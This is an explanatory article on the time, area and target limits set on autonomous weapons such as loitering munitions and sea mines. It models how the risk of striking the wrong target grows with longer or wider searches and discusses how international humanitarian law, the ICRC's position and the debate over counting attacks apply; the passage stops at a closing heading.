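# Loiter endurance, sensor range and the limits set on autonomous weapons

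## What engagement bounds are and who sets them

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human input once a person has activated it. Sea mines, which navies have laid for well over a century, fit this definition, as do the automatic guns that many warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could aim. Before activating such a weapon, its users normally limit where it can strike, for how long, against what and how many times. These limits are the weapon's engagement bounds.

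Munitions and drones can now stay in the air for hours and search wide areas, and the limits set on them may grow too. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, described "recent trends towards loosening the constraints" on where and against what armed forces use autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty of 1980, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

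### The basic terms

The ICRC definition depends on what happens after activation, the last human act before the weapon can strike on its own. Activation means arming a mine or launching a munition that flies without a radio link. From then on, sensors measure heat, shape, movement, weight, sound or radio emissions, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a stored pattern. This process does not require artificial intelligence, but it means the user cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

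The stored pattern is called the target profile. Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, explained the idea in a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes. An anti-personnel mine has the simplest profile, which is anything that presses on its plate with more than about 10 kilograms. A common anti-vehicle mine needs about 150 kilograms. These mines were designed for use against soldiers and vehicles, but they respond only to pressure, and researchers at Loughborough University found that a skipping child can press down with more than 150 kilograms. A strike on something that is not a lawful or intended target is called a false engagement, and most of the limits described below exist to prevent one.

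Moyes contrasts autonomous weapons with ordinary guns and bombs. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when", firing at a place where somebody has judged the enemy to be. The user of an autonomous weapon applies force to a "what", and the sensor's detections determine the place and time.

A loitering munition is an expendable armed aircraft that waits or searches over an area before it strikes. Its loiter endurance is how long it can stay aloft and search, and its sensor swath is the width of ground or sea that the sensor examines as it flies. Many loitering munitions are not autonomous weapons, because an operator watches the video and picks the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts only "certain" loitering munitions as autonomous weapons.

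Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, criticize this broad definition because it groups landmines with missile-armed drones and, read literally, includes combat dogs. They would start from a tidied version of it and add features as each debate requires, such as the degree of autonomy, the functions that run without a person, and whether the weapon is meant to target people or objects. Their criticism is fair, but the breadth does little harm when discussing limits, since for both mines and drones we need to ask how long and over what area they remain dangerous. Oddly, none of the ten features they describe is the duration or area of the search, though they leave their list open.

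### Why a cut link moves the decision forward

Communications denial means jamming or distance has cut the link between the weapon and its operator. While the link holds, the operator can look at each target, approve or refuse the strike, and call the weapon off if a bus drives into view. Once the link fails, the operator can no longer receive images from the weapon or send it orders.

The commander can then have the munition abort, which wastes the sortie, continue towards an object that a person has already picked out, or search and strike on its own. If it searches and strikes on its own, every judgement that the operator would have made on the spot has to become a setting before launch. A target profile replaces the operator's check that the object is a military vehicle, a line on a map replaces the check that it is clear of the village, and a time limit replaces the check that the attack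 is still on.

Settings are cruder than human judgement, and nobody can revise them in flight. The ICRC notes that human operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Communications denial removes that safeguard, so control of the weapon depends more on the bounds.

### The parts of a bound

The UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has more or less agreed on what a bound contains. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft with no legal force, lists the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The experts also wanted each weapon kept within a defined perimeter and restricted to military objects.

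The spatial bound is the engagement area, such as a box on a map, a stretch of sea or a radius around a ship. The time bound is the engagement window, which runs from activation until the authority to strike ends. A munition that flies at 150 kilometres an hour can get no further than 50 kilometres from its launcher in a twenty-minute window, but up to 1,350 kilometres in nine hours. A short window therefore limits the area even if nobody defines one, but defining one is essential when the window is long.

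Target types are the profiles that the user has switched on for the mission. A munition with a single warhead destroys itself when it hits, so the number of strikes matters mainly for weapons that can strike repeatedly, such as a gun with a full magazine or a drone that carries several bombs. It matters for them because, as Article 36 points out, each further strike is another chance for the profile to match the wrong thing.

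Permitted surroundings are a different kind of limit. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) separates controls on the weapon's own parameters from controls on the environment and from human supervision. A commander controls the environment by choosing a place without civilians, or by keeping civilians out with fences and guards, as treaty rules require for some landmines. No setting inside the weapon enforces this, so the weapon keeps working as before if the fence falls down or the guards flee.

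No single person fixes all of this. Armed forces divide the work differently, but the usual sequence has four people or offices in it.

- The designer chooses the engine, the sensor and the warhead, builds the target profiles, and decides which limits a user can set at all. If the software has no field for a time limit, no commander can enter one.
- The legal reviewer examines the weapon before the armed forces adopt it and asks whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer can clear a weapon for the open sea and refuse it for towns, or approve some profiles and reject others.
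- The commander sets the bounds for the particular attack: this area, this window, these profiles, this many strikes, with whatever is known about civilians nearby.
- The operator enters the settings and activates the weapon and, if there is a link, watches it and can stop it.

The weapon itself is not among those who set the bounds. The GGE on LAWS wanted states to ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. The word "significantly" leaves some room for minor changes. At the group's session in September 2026, according to an automatic UN transcript, Türkiye said it saw no bar to autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. On that reading, a munition could reroute around a storm within its authorised area but could not change the area itself.

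### The envelope, and four things that people confuse

Article 36 describes how these parts fit together. Sensors produce data, a computer or a simple mechanism analyses it, and the weapon applies force if the analysis fits the profile. The whole sequence runs without a person, inside what Moyes calls an "envelope" of time and space. Outside the envelope the weapon may be flying, but it cannot strike on its own. The person stays outside the envelope, so the larger it is, the more that person has to foresee.

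Moyes adds that the envelope can be smaller than the range or duration of the physical system, because the user can instruct the weapon to search for only part of its flight. Arguments about autonomous weapons often confuse the envelope with these physical limits. Four quantities need to be distinguished, and a hypothetical munition with nine hours of fuel shows how much they can differ.

| Quantity | What determines it | The invented munition |
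|---|---|---|
| What the hardware can do | Fuel, sensor, warhead | Nine hours aloft |
| What the software limits allow | Caps that the maker or the armed force has programmed | No window longer than two hours |
| What the commander authorises | The engagement bounds for this launch | Twenty minutes over a box of five kilometres by five |
| What happens in use | Targets, weather, faults, enemy jamming | A strike after twelve minutes, or none, and self-destruction at twenty |

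A munition may search the wrong area even if the commander set the right one, for example when the enemy feeds it false satellite signals. A commander who always enters the longest time window the software accepts is, perhaps without noticing, letting a programmer decide how long the weapon may search.

The most important gap is between what the hardware can do and what the commander authorises. In the example, the twenty-minute window is one twenty-seventh of the munition's endurance. Someone has chosen to leave the other eight hours and forty minutes of search time unused, and has to make that choice again at the next launch, even though the target may have escaped the last munition in its twenty-first minute.

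The gap is also hard to observe because manufacturers advertise endurance, while armed forces seldom publish the windows they authorise. A News, in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), noted that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks. An outsider can therefore use an advertised endurance of nine hours as evidence of what a commander could authorise, but can learn almost nothing from it about what any commander has authorised.

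### Four cases

A warship's close-in gun fires at small, fast objects heading for the ship. Its target profile is narrow, since little else at sea looks like a missile on that course. Its engagement area reaches a few kilometres at most, though it moves with the ship. The time window lasts as long as the crew leaves the gun in automatic mode. Supervision makes up for this because a sailor can cancel the firing, but only if the sailor stays alert. Article 36 considers a device that would hold fire when an aircraft crosses the gun's path, and regards the device as manageable so long as crews do not treat it as a reason to run the system continuously or to watch it less.

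A moored sea mine, by contrast, covers a small, fixed patch of water and strikes once. Unless a timer disarms it, it can stay active for months or years, by which time the war may have ended and the traffic changed. The mine has an engagement area, a target profile and a strike limit, but its time bound ranges from firm to missing, depending on whether the designer fitted a timer and how the navy set it.

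Radar-hunting loitering munitions, of which Israel's Harpy is the best known, circle until they detect an enemy radar's transmissions and then dive at the source. Their target profile is narrow, and the ICRC lists military radars among the objects that are military by their nature. But the profile covers only the transmitter, so a radar beside a clinic matches as well as one on a bare hill. Each munition can strike only once. Its area and time window can be as wide as its fuel permits, and only the commander's settings make them smaller. Of these four weapons, this is the one whose bounds a better engine can extend most directly.

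A drone that locks on to a target chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, even if it flies the last kilometre by itself. Article 36 puts such weapons in a separate category, in which a human has picked out the specific object, or at least its trace on the sensor, and the software only follows it. The impact could still occur within a range of times and places, and the lock can slip to another object, such as a car in front of the target. But the drone has no engagement bounds in the sense used here, because nobody has authorised it to look for other targets. Lundgren and Wood likewise find it much less troubling for software to track a target that a human has identified than to find one itself.

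The line between autonomous weapons and others is harder to draw when the target is a group. According to the UN transcript, the chair of the expert group recorded an understanding on this point in the September 2026 session. A particular formation that the attackers themselves have identified counts as a specific group of targets. A category within which the system determines which objects to strike does not, and a weapon used that way still fits the expert group's working description of an autonomous weapon. The same drone could be ordered to hit the six tanks now crossing a certain bridge, which are a specific group, or to hit tanks in the district, which are a category.

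### Open-ended autonomy

Open-ended autonomy is authority to strike with no limits of time or area except those the hardware imposes. The commander sets no envelope, so the weapon's fuel determines how long and how far it can operate.

Whether an authority is open-ended depends on how much its limits restrict the weapon. A nine-hour window has no effect on a munition that can fly for nine hours, and a window of eight and a half hours has little. One useful test is to ask how much longer or further the weapon would have searched without the limit. The answer can range from nothing to almost the whole flight, so open-endedness is a matter of degree. An authority can also be open-ended in one respect but not another. The old sea mine, for example, had a fixed position but no time limit.

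Open-ended authority can still be narrow. A small drone with a twenty-minute battery and no time limit searches for only a sixth as long as a munition that can fly for nine hours but that its commander has restricted to two. On the day of the launch, the munition may well be more dangerous, especially if it flies over farmland and the drone flies over empty sea. But if engineers fit a better battery, the drone's search time grows to forty minutes, or four hours, without anyone deciding that it should, while the munition's stays at two hours until a commander changes it.

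## How longer and wider searches change the chance of a wrong strike

A munition that searches for four hours instead of twenty minutes examines twelve times as much ground. How much this raises the chance of a false engagement depends on what is on the ground, and can be worked out with a fairly short calculation. Most of the mathematics comes from the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school in Ohio. In the early 2000s its engineers studied autonomous loitering munitions that hunt for vehicles, which they called wide area search munitions.

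### One munition with one warhead

A munition with a sensor swath w kilometres wide, flying at v kilometres an hour, searches w·v·t square kilometres in t hours if its strips never overlap. With a swath of one kilometre and a speed of 100 kilometres an hour, it searches 50 square kilometres in half an hour and 900 in nine hours.

Both real targets and lookalikes on that ground can trigger a strike. Real targets have a density of D per square kilometre, and the sensor recognises each one it passes over with probability p. Lookalikes, such as tractors, buses, decoys and wrecked tanks, have a density of N per square kilometre, and the sensor mistakes each one it passes over for a target with probability q.

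On average, then, each square kilometre yields pD correct identifications and qN wrong ones. The munition has one warhead, so the first identification ends the flight, whether it is right or wrong. The chance that it is wrong is qN/(pD + qN). The chance that the munition has struck anything by time t is 1 − exp(−(pD + qN)·w·v·t), because every further square kilometre cuts the chance of a flight without a strike by the same fraction. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a false engagement by time t:

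[qN / (pD + qN)] × [1 − exp(−(pD + qN)·w·v·t)]

Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derived the same result in different symbols. It rests on several assumptions:

- Targets and lookalikes lie scattered at random, independently of each other, with the same average density everywhere.
- Nothing on the ground moves during the search.
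- The munition flies at constant height and speed and never covers the same ground twice.
- p and q are the same for every object and throughout the flight.
- The munition attacks the first object that it classifies as a target, and nobody can intervene.

Most of these assumptions fail on real battlefields. Armies move in columns, and civilian traffic is heaviest on the roads that armies also use. The last assumption is realistic for a weapon without a radio link and is common in search theory. *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets*, for instance, deals with a searcher who must decide about each contact on the spot and commits to the first one accepted.

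The table below uses invented numbers that don't describe any real weapon: a swath of 1 kilometre, a speed of 100 kilometres an hour, p of 0.9, q of 0.005 and one lookalike per square kilometre.

| Density of real targets | Outcome | After 30 minutes | After 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common: one per 50 sq km (D = 0.02) | False engagement | 15% | 22% |
| | Strike on a real target | 53% | 78% |
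| | No strike | 32% | under 1% |
| Scarce: one per 2,000 sq km (D = 0.0005) | False engagement | 22% | 91% |
| | Strike on a real target | 2% | 8% |
| | No strike | 76% | 1% |

Where targets are common, the munition almost always strikes something within two hours, so the remaining seven hours add almost nothing to the risk of a wrong strike. Where targets are scarce, the risk climbs for most of the flight. It is already 31% after 45 minutes, the planned endurance of a US Army loitering munition that Schulz (2003) described in *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory*.

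Militaries buy endurance to find scarce targets. A commander who faces a tank in every 50 square kilometres has little use for nine hours of search. Nine hours is much more useful to a commander hunting a few hidden missile launchers, or radars that seldom transmit, and the 91% figure applies to that case.

A shorter time limit reduces the number of strikes but does not make any of them more accurate. The fraction of strikes that are wrong, qN/(pD + qN), does not depend on t, so a strike in the first minute is as likely to be wrong as one in the ninth hour. With scarce targets, 92% of strikes are wrong however short the limit is. If a commander responds to each half hour without a strike by sending another munition over the next 50 square kilometres until one strikes, eighteen launches carry the same risk as a single nine-hour flight. The limit lowers that risk only if someone checks between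 launches whether there are still targets in the area, and launches nothing if there are none.

### Wider and faster

Swath, speed and time appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling the swath has the same effect as doubling the time. A munition with a two-kilometre swath covers the 900 square kilometres in four and a half hours, and the risk with scarce targets is again 91%. Under a fixed time limit, a munition can therefore search more ground whenever engineers fit a wider sensor or a faster engine, which a limit in square kilometres would prevent.

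This equivalence favours the wider sensor because it assumes that sensor recognises objects as well as the narrow one. *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005) models sensor quality as falling when the aircraft covers ground faster. Doubling the coverage rate halves a number that measures how well the sensor tells targets from lookalikes, so if p stays the same, q roughly doubles. In the invented example with common targets, the risk is 20% for an hour with the one-kilometre swath. Half an hour with a two-kilometre swath covers the same ground, but with the poorer recognition Kish describes, the risk is 33%.

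### Searching the same ground again

A small engagement area does not necessarily keep the risk of a wrong strike low if the time window is long. Suppose a commander confines the munition to a box of five kilometres by five, which it can cover in fifteen minutes. In nine hours it passes over the box 36 times. If the real targets have left and only 25 lookalikes remain, the chance of a false engagement on the first pass is 12%.

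After the first pass, the risk depends on why the sensor makes mistakes. If its errors are independent from one look to the next, each later pass is as risky as a pass over new ground, and the chance of a false engagement reaches 99% by the end of the flight. If the sensor always misreads the same objects and always clears the others, later passes add no risk, and the chance stays at 12%.

Errors in repeated looks at the same object are partly linked. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, gives an example with three types of lookalike, which sensors misread 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, with an average of 10%. If one munition misreads an object, the chance that the next will misread it too rises to 14.5%, because the object probably belongs to one of the more confusing types. If the first munition reads the object correctly, the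 chance falls only to 9.5%. The same arithmetic applies when a single munition returns to an object, so one correct reading is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Jacques expects a much closer link when munitions fly the same path in the same direction.

New arrivals also raise the risk. If ten more lookalikes drive into the search area every hour, the chance of a wrong strike reaches 44% in nine hours, even if the sensor always classifies the same object the same way.

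Whether independent errors are good or bad therefore depends on the rule for striking. If any single "yes" is enough, they give each object many chances to trigger a strike. If a second munition has to confirm the first one's identification, they reduce the risk of a wrong strike, because two munitions will seldom make the same mistake. In the invented example with scarce targets, confirmation by an independent second munition would reduce the nine-hour risk from 91% to 2%. But if the second munition repeated the first one's mistake half the time, the risk would still be 80%.

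Jacques simulated pairs of munitions searching for a single target, with the second munition confirming the target before an attack. With a lethal warhead and a false attack rate of 0.05 per square kilometre, confirmation raised the chance of destroying the target from 20% to 49%. At a tenth of that rate, it lowered the chance from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. Schulz reviewed related simulations and reports that munitions do not always perform better when they attack together, but do when they also identify targets together.

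### How readily the weapon strikes

So far p and q have been fixed, but the designer or mission planner can choose them within limits. The software scores how closely an object matches the target profile and declares a target when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises p, because the munition misses fewer real targets, and raises q as well.

Kish and colleagues looked for the threshold that gives the best chance of hitting a target while keeping the chance of a false attack below a cap. In one of their examples, the munition passes an average of five targets and fifty lookalikes. With no cap, the best threshold gives a 79% chance of attacking a target and a 16% chance of attacking a lookalike. Capping the chance of a false attack at 10% lowers the chance of attacking a target to 71%. Giving up eight percentage points to cut false attacks by more than a third seems worthwhile,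 though it would be less so with a poorer sensor.

Kish and colleagues also let the threshold vary during the flight. Early on, a false attack throws away the rest of the search. In the last minutes there is almost no search time left to lose. Without a cap on the chance of a false attack, the best plan is to lower the threshold steadily and, just before the end, attack every object the sensor detects. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. It would combine very badly with a time limit, because the munition would be most indiscriminate just before the limit took effect, however short the window was.

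An attacker gains little by varying the threshold during flight. In the two examples where targets were equally likely to be anywhere, a varying threshold improved the chance of a correct attack by at most 3.6% over the best fixed one, and a tight cap on false attacks removed most of the variation in the threshold. A designer could forbid loosening the threshold in flight with almost no loss of military effectiveness.

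### Platforms that can strike more than once

The owner of a single-use munition loses it in every wrong strike, and so has a selfish reason to keep q low. A reusable drone with several bombs can keep attacking after a wrong strike. If its supply of weapons were unlimited, the expected number of wrong strikes would be q·N·w·v·t, whatever the number of real targets. In the invented example, that is an average of one every two hours, or 4.5 in a nine-hour flight.

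Limiting a drone to a small magazine does not make it much safer. When targets are common, a drone with four bombs has a 62% chance of making at least one false engagement in nine hours, compared with 22% for the single-warhead munition. When targets are scarce, the drone uses more than three of its four bombs on false engagements, on average.

Kish analysed vehicles with one warhead, several, or an unlimited number. He proved that a vehicle with unlimited warheads and no cap on false attacks hits the most targets by attacking every object it encounters. He calls this impractical, but it shows how much a single-warhead munition's selectivity depends on its having only one warhead. A drone that returns to base and reloads lacks that limit, so it needs a cap on false attacks to make it selective.

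Extra weapons may not help the attacker much. Kish imagines a commander who wants a better than 50% chance of attacking one strategic target and a less than 30% chance of attacking anything else. With one, two, three or five warheads, the commander cannot meet both demands. In a second example, also with a single target, more warheads add little if the commander accepts at most a 20% chance of any false attack. There are so many lookalikes that the first attack is already quite likely to be false.

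### Old information

All these calculations start from a chosen search area, and its size often depends on the age of the last sighting. After one hour, a ship moving at 20 knots can be anywhere within 20 nautical miles of its last known position, a circle of about 1,260 square nautical miles. After three hours the circle is nine times as large, about 11,300 square nautical miles, because the area grows with the square of the delay. This growth was a central difficulty for the Tomahawk anti-ship missile during the Cold War.

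The number of lookalikes grows with the area. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is one other vessel for every 100 square nautical miles. The circle then holds about 13 other vessels after one hour and 113 after three, but only one real target. Jacques, like Kish and colleagues, gives formulas for this case, in which a single target could be anywhere in the area. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.005 as before, a weapon that searches the whole circle has a 3% chance of hitting the wrong vessel after a one-hour delay and a 26% chance after three hours.

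Those figures treat the ship as stationary once the search begins, which makes the weapon look more capable than it is. If the sighting is an hour old when the weapon arrives, the weapon has to sweep at least about 5,000 square nautical miles an hour to catch up with the growing circle. A sensor with a swath of ten nautical miles would have to travel at 500 knots. Even then the sweep takes another hour, and by the end the circle is four times its original size. The ship could also slip back into water that the weapon has already searched. A navy with slow reconnaissance therefore has good reason to want longer endurance and wider sensors, although a faster report from the scout would reduce the area much more easily.

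Searching the whole area does not always help the attacker. Kish and colleagues consider a munition that spirals outward from the point where intelligence places the target. It is likely to find the target near that point and meets mostly lookalikes further out. In their first case, the munition searches out to ten times the standard deviation of the position estimate, with a fixed threshold and a 20% cap on false attacks. Meeting that cap requires a threshold so strict that the munition has less than a 6% chance of attacking the target.

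If the threshold can vary, the best plan is to switch the sensor off beyond a certain radius, and the results improve substantially. The lower the cap, the smaller this radius is. In this case, a commander who sets an engagement area well short of the munition's range gets a safer and more effective weapon. This benefit disappears where the target could be anywhere.

### What a better sensor could do

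Better hardware can also reduce the risk. Suppose engineers cut q from 0.005 to 0.0005 and everything else in the example with scarce targets stays the same. The chance of a false engagement falls from 22% to about 2% in a thirty-minute window, and from 91% to 30% in a nine-hour window. The new sensor is still riskier over nine hours than the old one was over thirty minutes.

With this improvement, the commander can either keep the window at thirty minutes and cut the risk of a wrong strike to about a ninth of what it was, or keep the risk at 22% and extend the window to about five hours and forty minutes. Both choices are defensible, and there is no physical reason to prefer one over the other.

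If a sensor's swath doubles with no loss of accuracy, the munition can search the same area in fifteen minutes instead of thirty, so the commander could halve the search window. The risk per square kilometre would be the same, but fewer vehicles would have time to drive into the area, and the intelligence behind the launch would be fresher. A commander who wants the same result as before therefore has a reason to shorten the window, while one who wants more targets will keep it as it is.

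### What tests have measured

The two quantities that matter most in the formula are q and N. Jacques calls their product the false target attack rate and describes it as the single most critical factor in the success of these munitions. For one munition looking for one target in 50 square kilometres, the chance of success drops steeply once the rate exceeds about 0.01 per square kilometre. The invented numbers give a rate of 0.005, about half that threshold.

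In *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993) tested software that looked for tanks, armoured personnel carriers and howitzers in radar images. The images covered 5 square kilometres of ground without targets and 339 target vehicles, 162 of them under radar camouflage. The software's first stage picked out bright spots and produced about 30 false alarms per square kilometre. A second stage, which examined texture, reduced these to 3, and a third, which compared shapes with stored patterns, reduced them to 0.3. The software still found 70% of the camouflaged vehicles. It found all of the others, but Novak and colleagues had used those to tune it.

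A single-warhead munition with these results and the swath and speed of the invented example would almost certainly strike something within half an hour. About 96% of the time it would strike the wrong thing, even if there were a real target in every 50 square kilometres. The results are more than thirty years old and are weak evidence about current software. The false-alarm rate is also imprecise, because 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre over 5 square kilometres is only one or two objects.

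Flight tests of the munitions do not show how often they would strike the wrong target. The best-known American design was the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a miniature missile with a laser-radar seeker. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that an unpowered version picked out a Scud missile launcher from an array of tank targets. This was one correct choice among military vehicles, so it provides no estimate of how often the seeker would attack a civilian vehicle such as a school bus. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a later test had an operator in the loop and that there were five successful flights in total.

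Five flights are too few to establish a small error rate. To show with 95% confidence that q is below 0.005, a tester would have to test about 600 different lookalikes without a mistake. As a cheaper alternative to firing munitions, Jacques suggests carrying the sensor over the ground on another aircraft and counting what it would have attacked.

Even a good measurement of q may not apply in other conditions. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body, studied false alarms by human observers in US Army perception experiments. In one test, observers had become used to seeing many targets, and their false alarms closely tracked how cluttered the scene was. The relationship did not hold for observers in different conditions. Recognition software can also behave differently in places unlike those where engineers tuned it.

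N varies even more. Jacques notes that a munition looking for a Scud launcher in the desert will make far fewer false attacks than one looking for a command van near a highway junction. A manufacturer can measure q on a test range and list it in a specification, but N depends on the place and the hour, so someone has to estimate it again for every launch and for every hour of the window.

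## How far ahead a commander can judge an attack

A weapon whose sensor identifies every object correctly can still strike something that nobody may lawfully attack. Suppose an army is using a farmer's truck when a commander activates a munition, but returns the truck an hour before the munition correctly recognises it. The commander relied on a fact that stopped being true after activation, and the law of war holds the people who launch an attack responsible for such facts.

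### What the law requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac set them out in a 2021 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and note that lawyers generally regard them as customary law, which binds every party to a conflict. Each rule depends on facts that can change while a weapon is searching.

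- Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A barn full of shells meets this test until the army moves the shells.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both sides of the comparison can change. A market fills up in the morning, and a bridge that an armoured column is about to cross loses much of its military value once the column is over.
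- Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and warning civilians where circumstances permit. Verification can go out of date, and civilians who left after a warning may come back.
- The duty to cancel or suspend applies when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. Somebody has to notice the change and have a way of stopping the weapon.

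The Protocol also prohibits indiscriminate attacks. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out, these include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A commander who activates a munition without knowing what might trigger it risks breaking this rule even if the munition happens to hit a tank.

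### The ICRC's argument

The ICRC published its four-step legal argument in October 2025 and reissued it, with an executive summary, in a version dated December 2025.

1. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike.
2. Only people can make the legal judgements, and after activation no person takes part in selecting targets. The user must therefore be satisfied at activation that every possible strike, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, would be lawful.
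3. The chance that circumstances change before a strike grows with the area and the duration, and with how quickly things change in that place.
4. Commanders can make this judgement only if something limits the number of possible outcomes, so there must be limits on duration and area.

The first step follows from the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. It matters less in some cases than in others. For example, a commander who activates a munition for five minutes against the only warship in a strait has nearly chosen the target.

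The second step is the most demanding. Taken literally, a duty to ensure that "any and all" strikes comply would rule out every autonomous weapon, since every sensor sometimes makes mistakes. But the ICRC also writes of "reasonably foreseeable" changes and of a user who is "reasonably satisfied", which makes the standard more workable. In its example, launching a munition set to strike troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it.

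The third step is an empirical claim, and the ICRC offers no measurements to support it. As a simple model, suppose that changes that matter, such as a bus taking an unusual road, occur at random at a rate of c per square kilometre per hour. The chance of at least one in an area of A square kilometres over t hours is 1 − exp(−c·A·t). With an invented rate of 0.01, an area of 25 square kilometres has an 8% chance of a change in twenty minutes and a 78% chance in six hours. Over 100 square kilometres, the six-hour chance is above 99%, but it falls to 6% if the rate is one hundredth as high.

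The claim therefore holds wherever conditions change, but the size of the effect depends on the place. The same six hours might be reasonable over a remote desert but reckless over farmland. This may be why the ICRC does not name a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. Its argument shows that some limit is necessary but does not determine what that limit should be.

This risk is separate from the sensor errors that accumulate as a munition searches more ground. A better sensor reduces those errors, but the commander may still not know whether a school has reopened next to the target. The ICRC therefore also wants to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, limit the number of strikes, keep the weapons away from civilians, and have a person able to supervise and intervene. Where supervision isn't feasible, it wants the weapon to have an effective way to destroy or neutralise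 itself.

A likely objection is that the law requires only feasible precautions, and a commander cannot recall a munition once jamming has cut the link. The ICRC replies that the commander chose the munition, so precautions that would have been feasible with another available weapon still count. The rules may therefore require the commander to use a remotely piloted drone, or a munition that accepts a recall order, when one would work. The reply is weaker where jamming would defeat every alternative, which is also where armed forces most want autonomous weapons.

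### What counts as one attack

Most of these rules apply to an "attack", which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The drafters did not settle how to count attacks when a single launch leads to several strikes hours apart, or at what point such an attack begins. The ICRC says that views differ but does not name those who disagree with its own.

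In a hypothetical mission, a drone with three bombs is launched at 06:00 over a district of 100 square kilometres, with authority to strike until noon. It hits a radar at 07:00, a missile launcher at 09:30 and an army fuel truck beside a roadside market at 11:45. The table shows three ways to apply the law to this flight.

| Reading | Attacks | Start | What the commander must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
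| Each strike is an attack that begins at activation (the ICRC) | Three | All at 06:00 | Before launch, whether every strike that could happen in the district before noon would be lawful, normally weighing each on its own |
| The whole flight is one attack | One | 06:00 | Before launch, whether the total expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the total expected advantage |
| Each attack begins when the weapon selects a target | Three | About 07:00, 09:30 and 11:45 | Whether each strike is lawful at the time of selection, when no person is involved |

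The single-attack reading matters most for proportionality. Judged alone, the strike on the fuel truck might be unlawful because it would kill shoppers to destroy one tank of diesel. If the truck is counted together with a radar and a missile launcher, the same deaths might seem acceptable. The drone still could not attack civilian objects, because distinction applies to everything it strikes, but the value of the morning's targets could be used to justify harm at midday.

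Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have emphasised that commanders should assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes belong together. If several munitions attack the radars of one air-defence system, the commander may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the effort to break the system. Otherwise each strike needs its own assessment. Even an attack assessed as a whole must be "a finite event with defined limits". In the example, the radar and the launcher might belong to one system, but the fuel truck probably does not.

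If each attack starts when the weapon selects a target, nobody is there at 07:00 to make the judgement. The ICRC uses this difficulty to support starting the attack at activation. It also cites as a precedent the 1996 rules on landmines, under which several duties that normally govern attacks apply as soon as soldiers lay the mine. A defender of the later start could answer that the Protocol addresses some of its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon" an attack, so they already apply to the commander planning at 06:00.

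Even with that answer, the two readings impose different duties between strikes. Suppose a scout reports at 08:00 that refugees are entering the district, and the drone can still receive a recall order. If the attack began at 06:00, the commander must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it. If the next attack begins only at 09:30, there is no attack to cancel yet. The commander would still have a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations, but that duty is looser than a duty to stop a particular attack.

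Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, has proposed a way to count autonomous attacks. According to the institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024), which summarises his work, there is no consensus on what one autonomous attack is. In its example, a commander activates a weapon at noon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the same weapon fires six shots at four other tanks. Counting shots gives thirteen attacks, counting targets gives eight, and counting activations would give two.

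Kwik's own method counts shots that are close together in time and space as one attack, which gives five attacks. He prefers this middle course because treating every shot as an attack could make autonomous weapons unusable, while treating every activation as one would allow extensive activity under a single legal assessment. Under his test, the six-hour flight would probably involve three attacks, since hours separate the strikes. An advantage of the test is that it depends on what the weapon does rather than how long it can fly, though it leaves the commander a good deal of discretion over what counts as "close together".

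Article 36 has warned against stretching the idea of an attack, as has Moyes in work with the researcher Heather Roff. They worry that if an attack can be as large as the weapon's operation, one human decision will cover more and more force over a wider area and a longer time. If engineers double the drone's endurance, the single-attack reading lets one legal judgement cover twelve hours instead of six. The ICRC's reading does not automatically prevent this, because the commander still makes all the judgements in one sitting before launch. But it makes the longer flight harder to justify, since the commander would have to foresee each possible strike up to the twelfth hour.

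### Targets that stay targets

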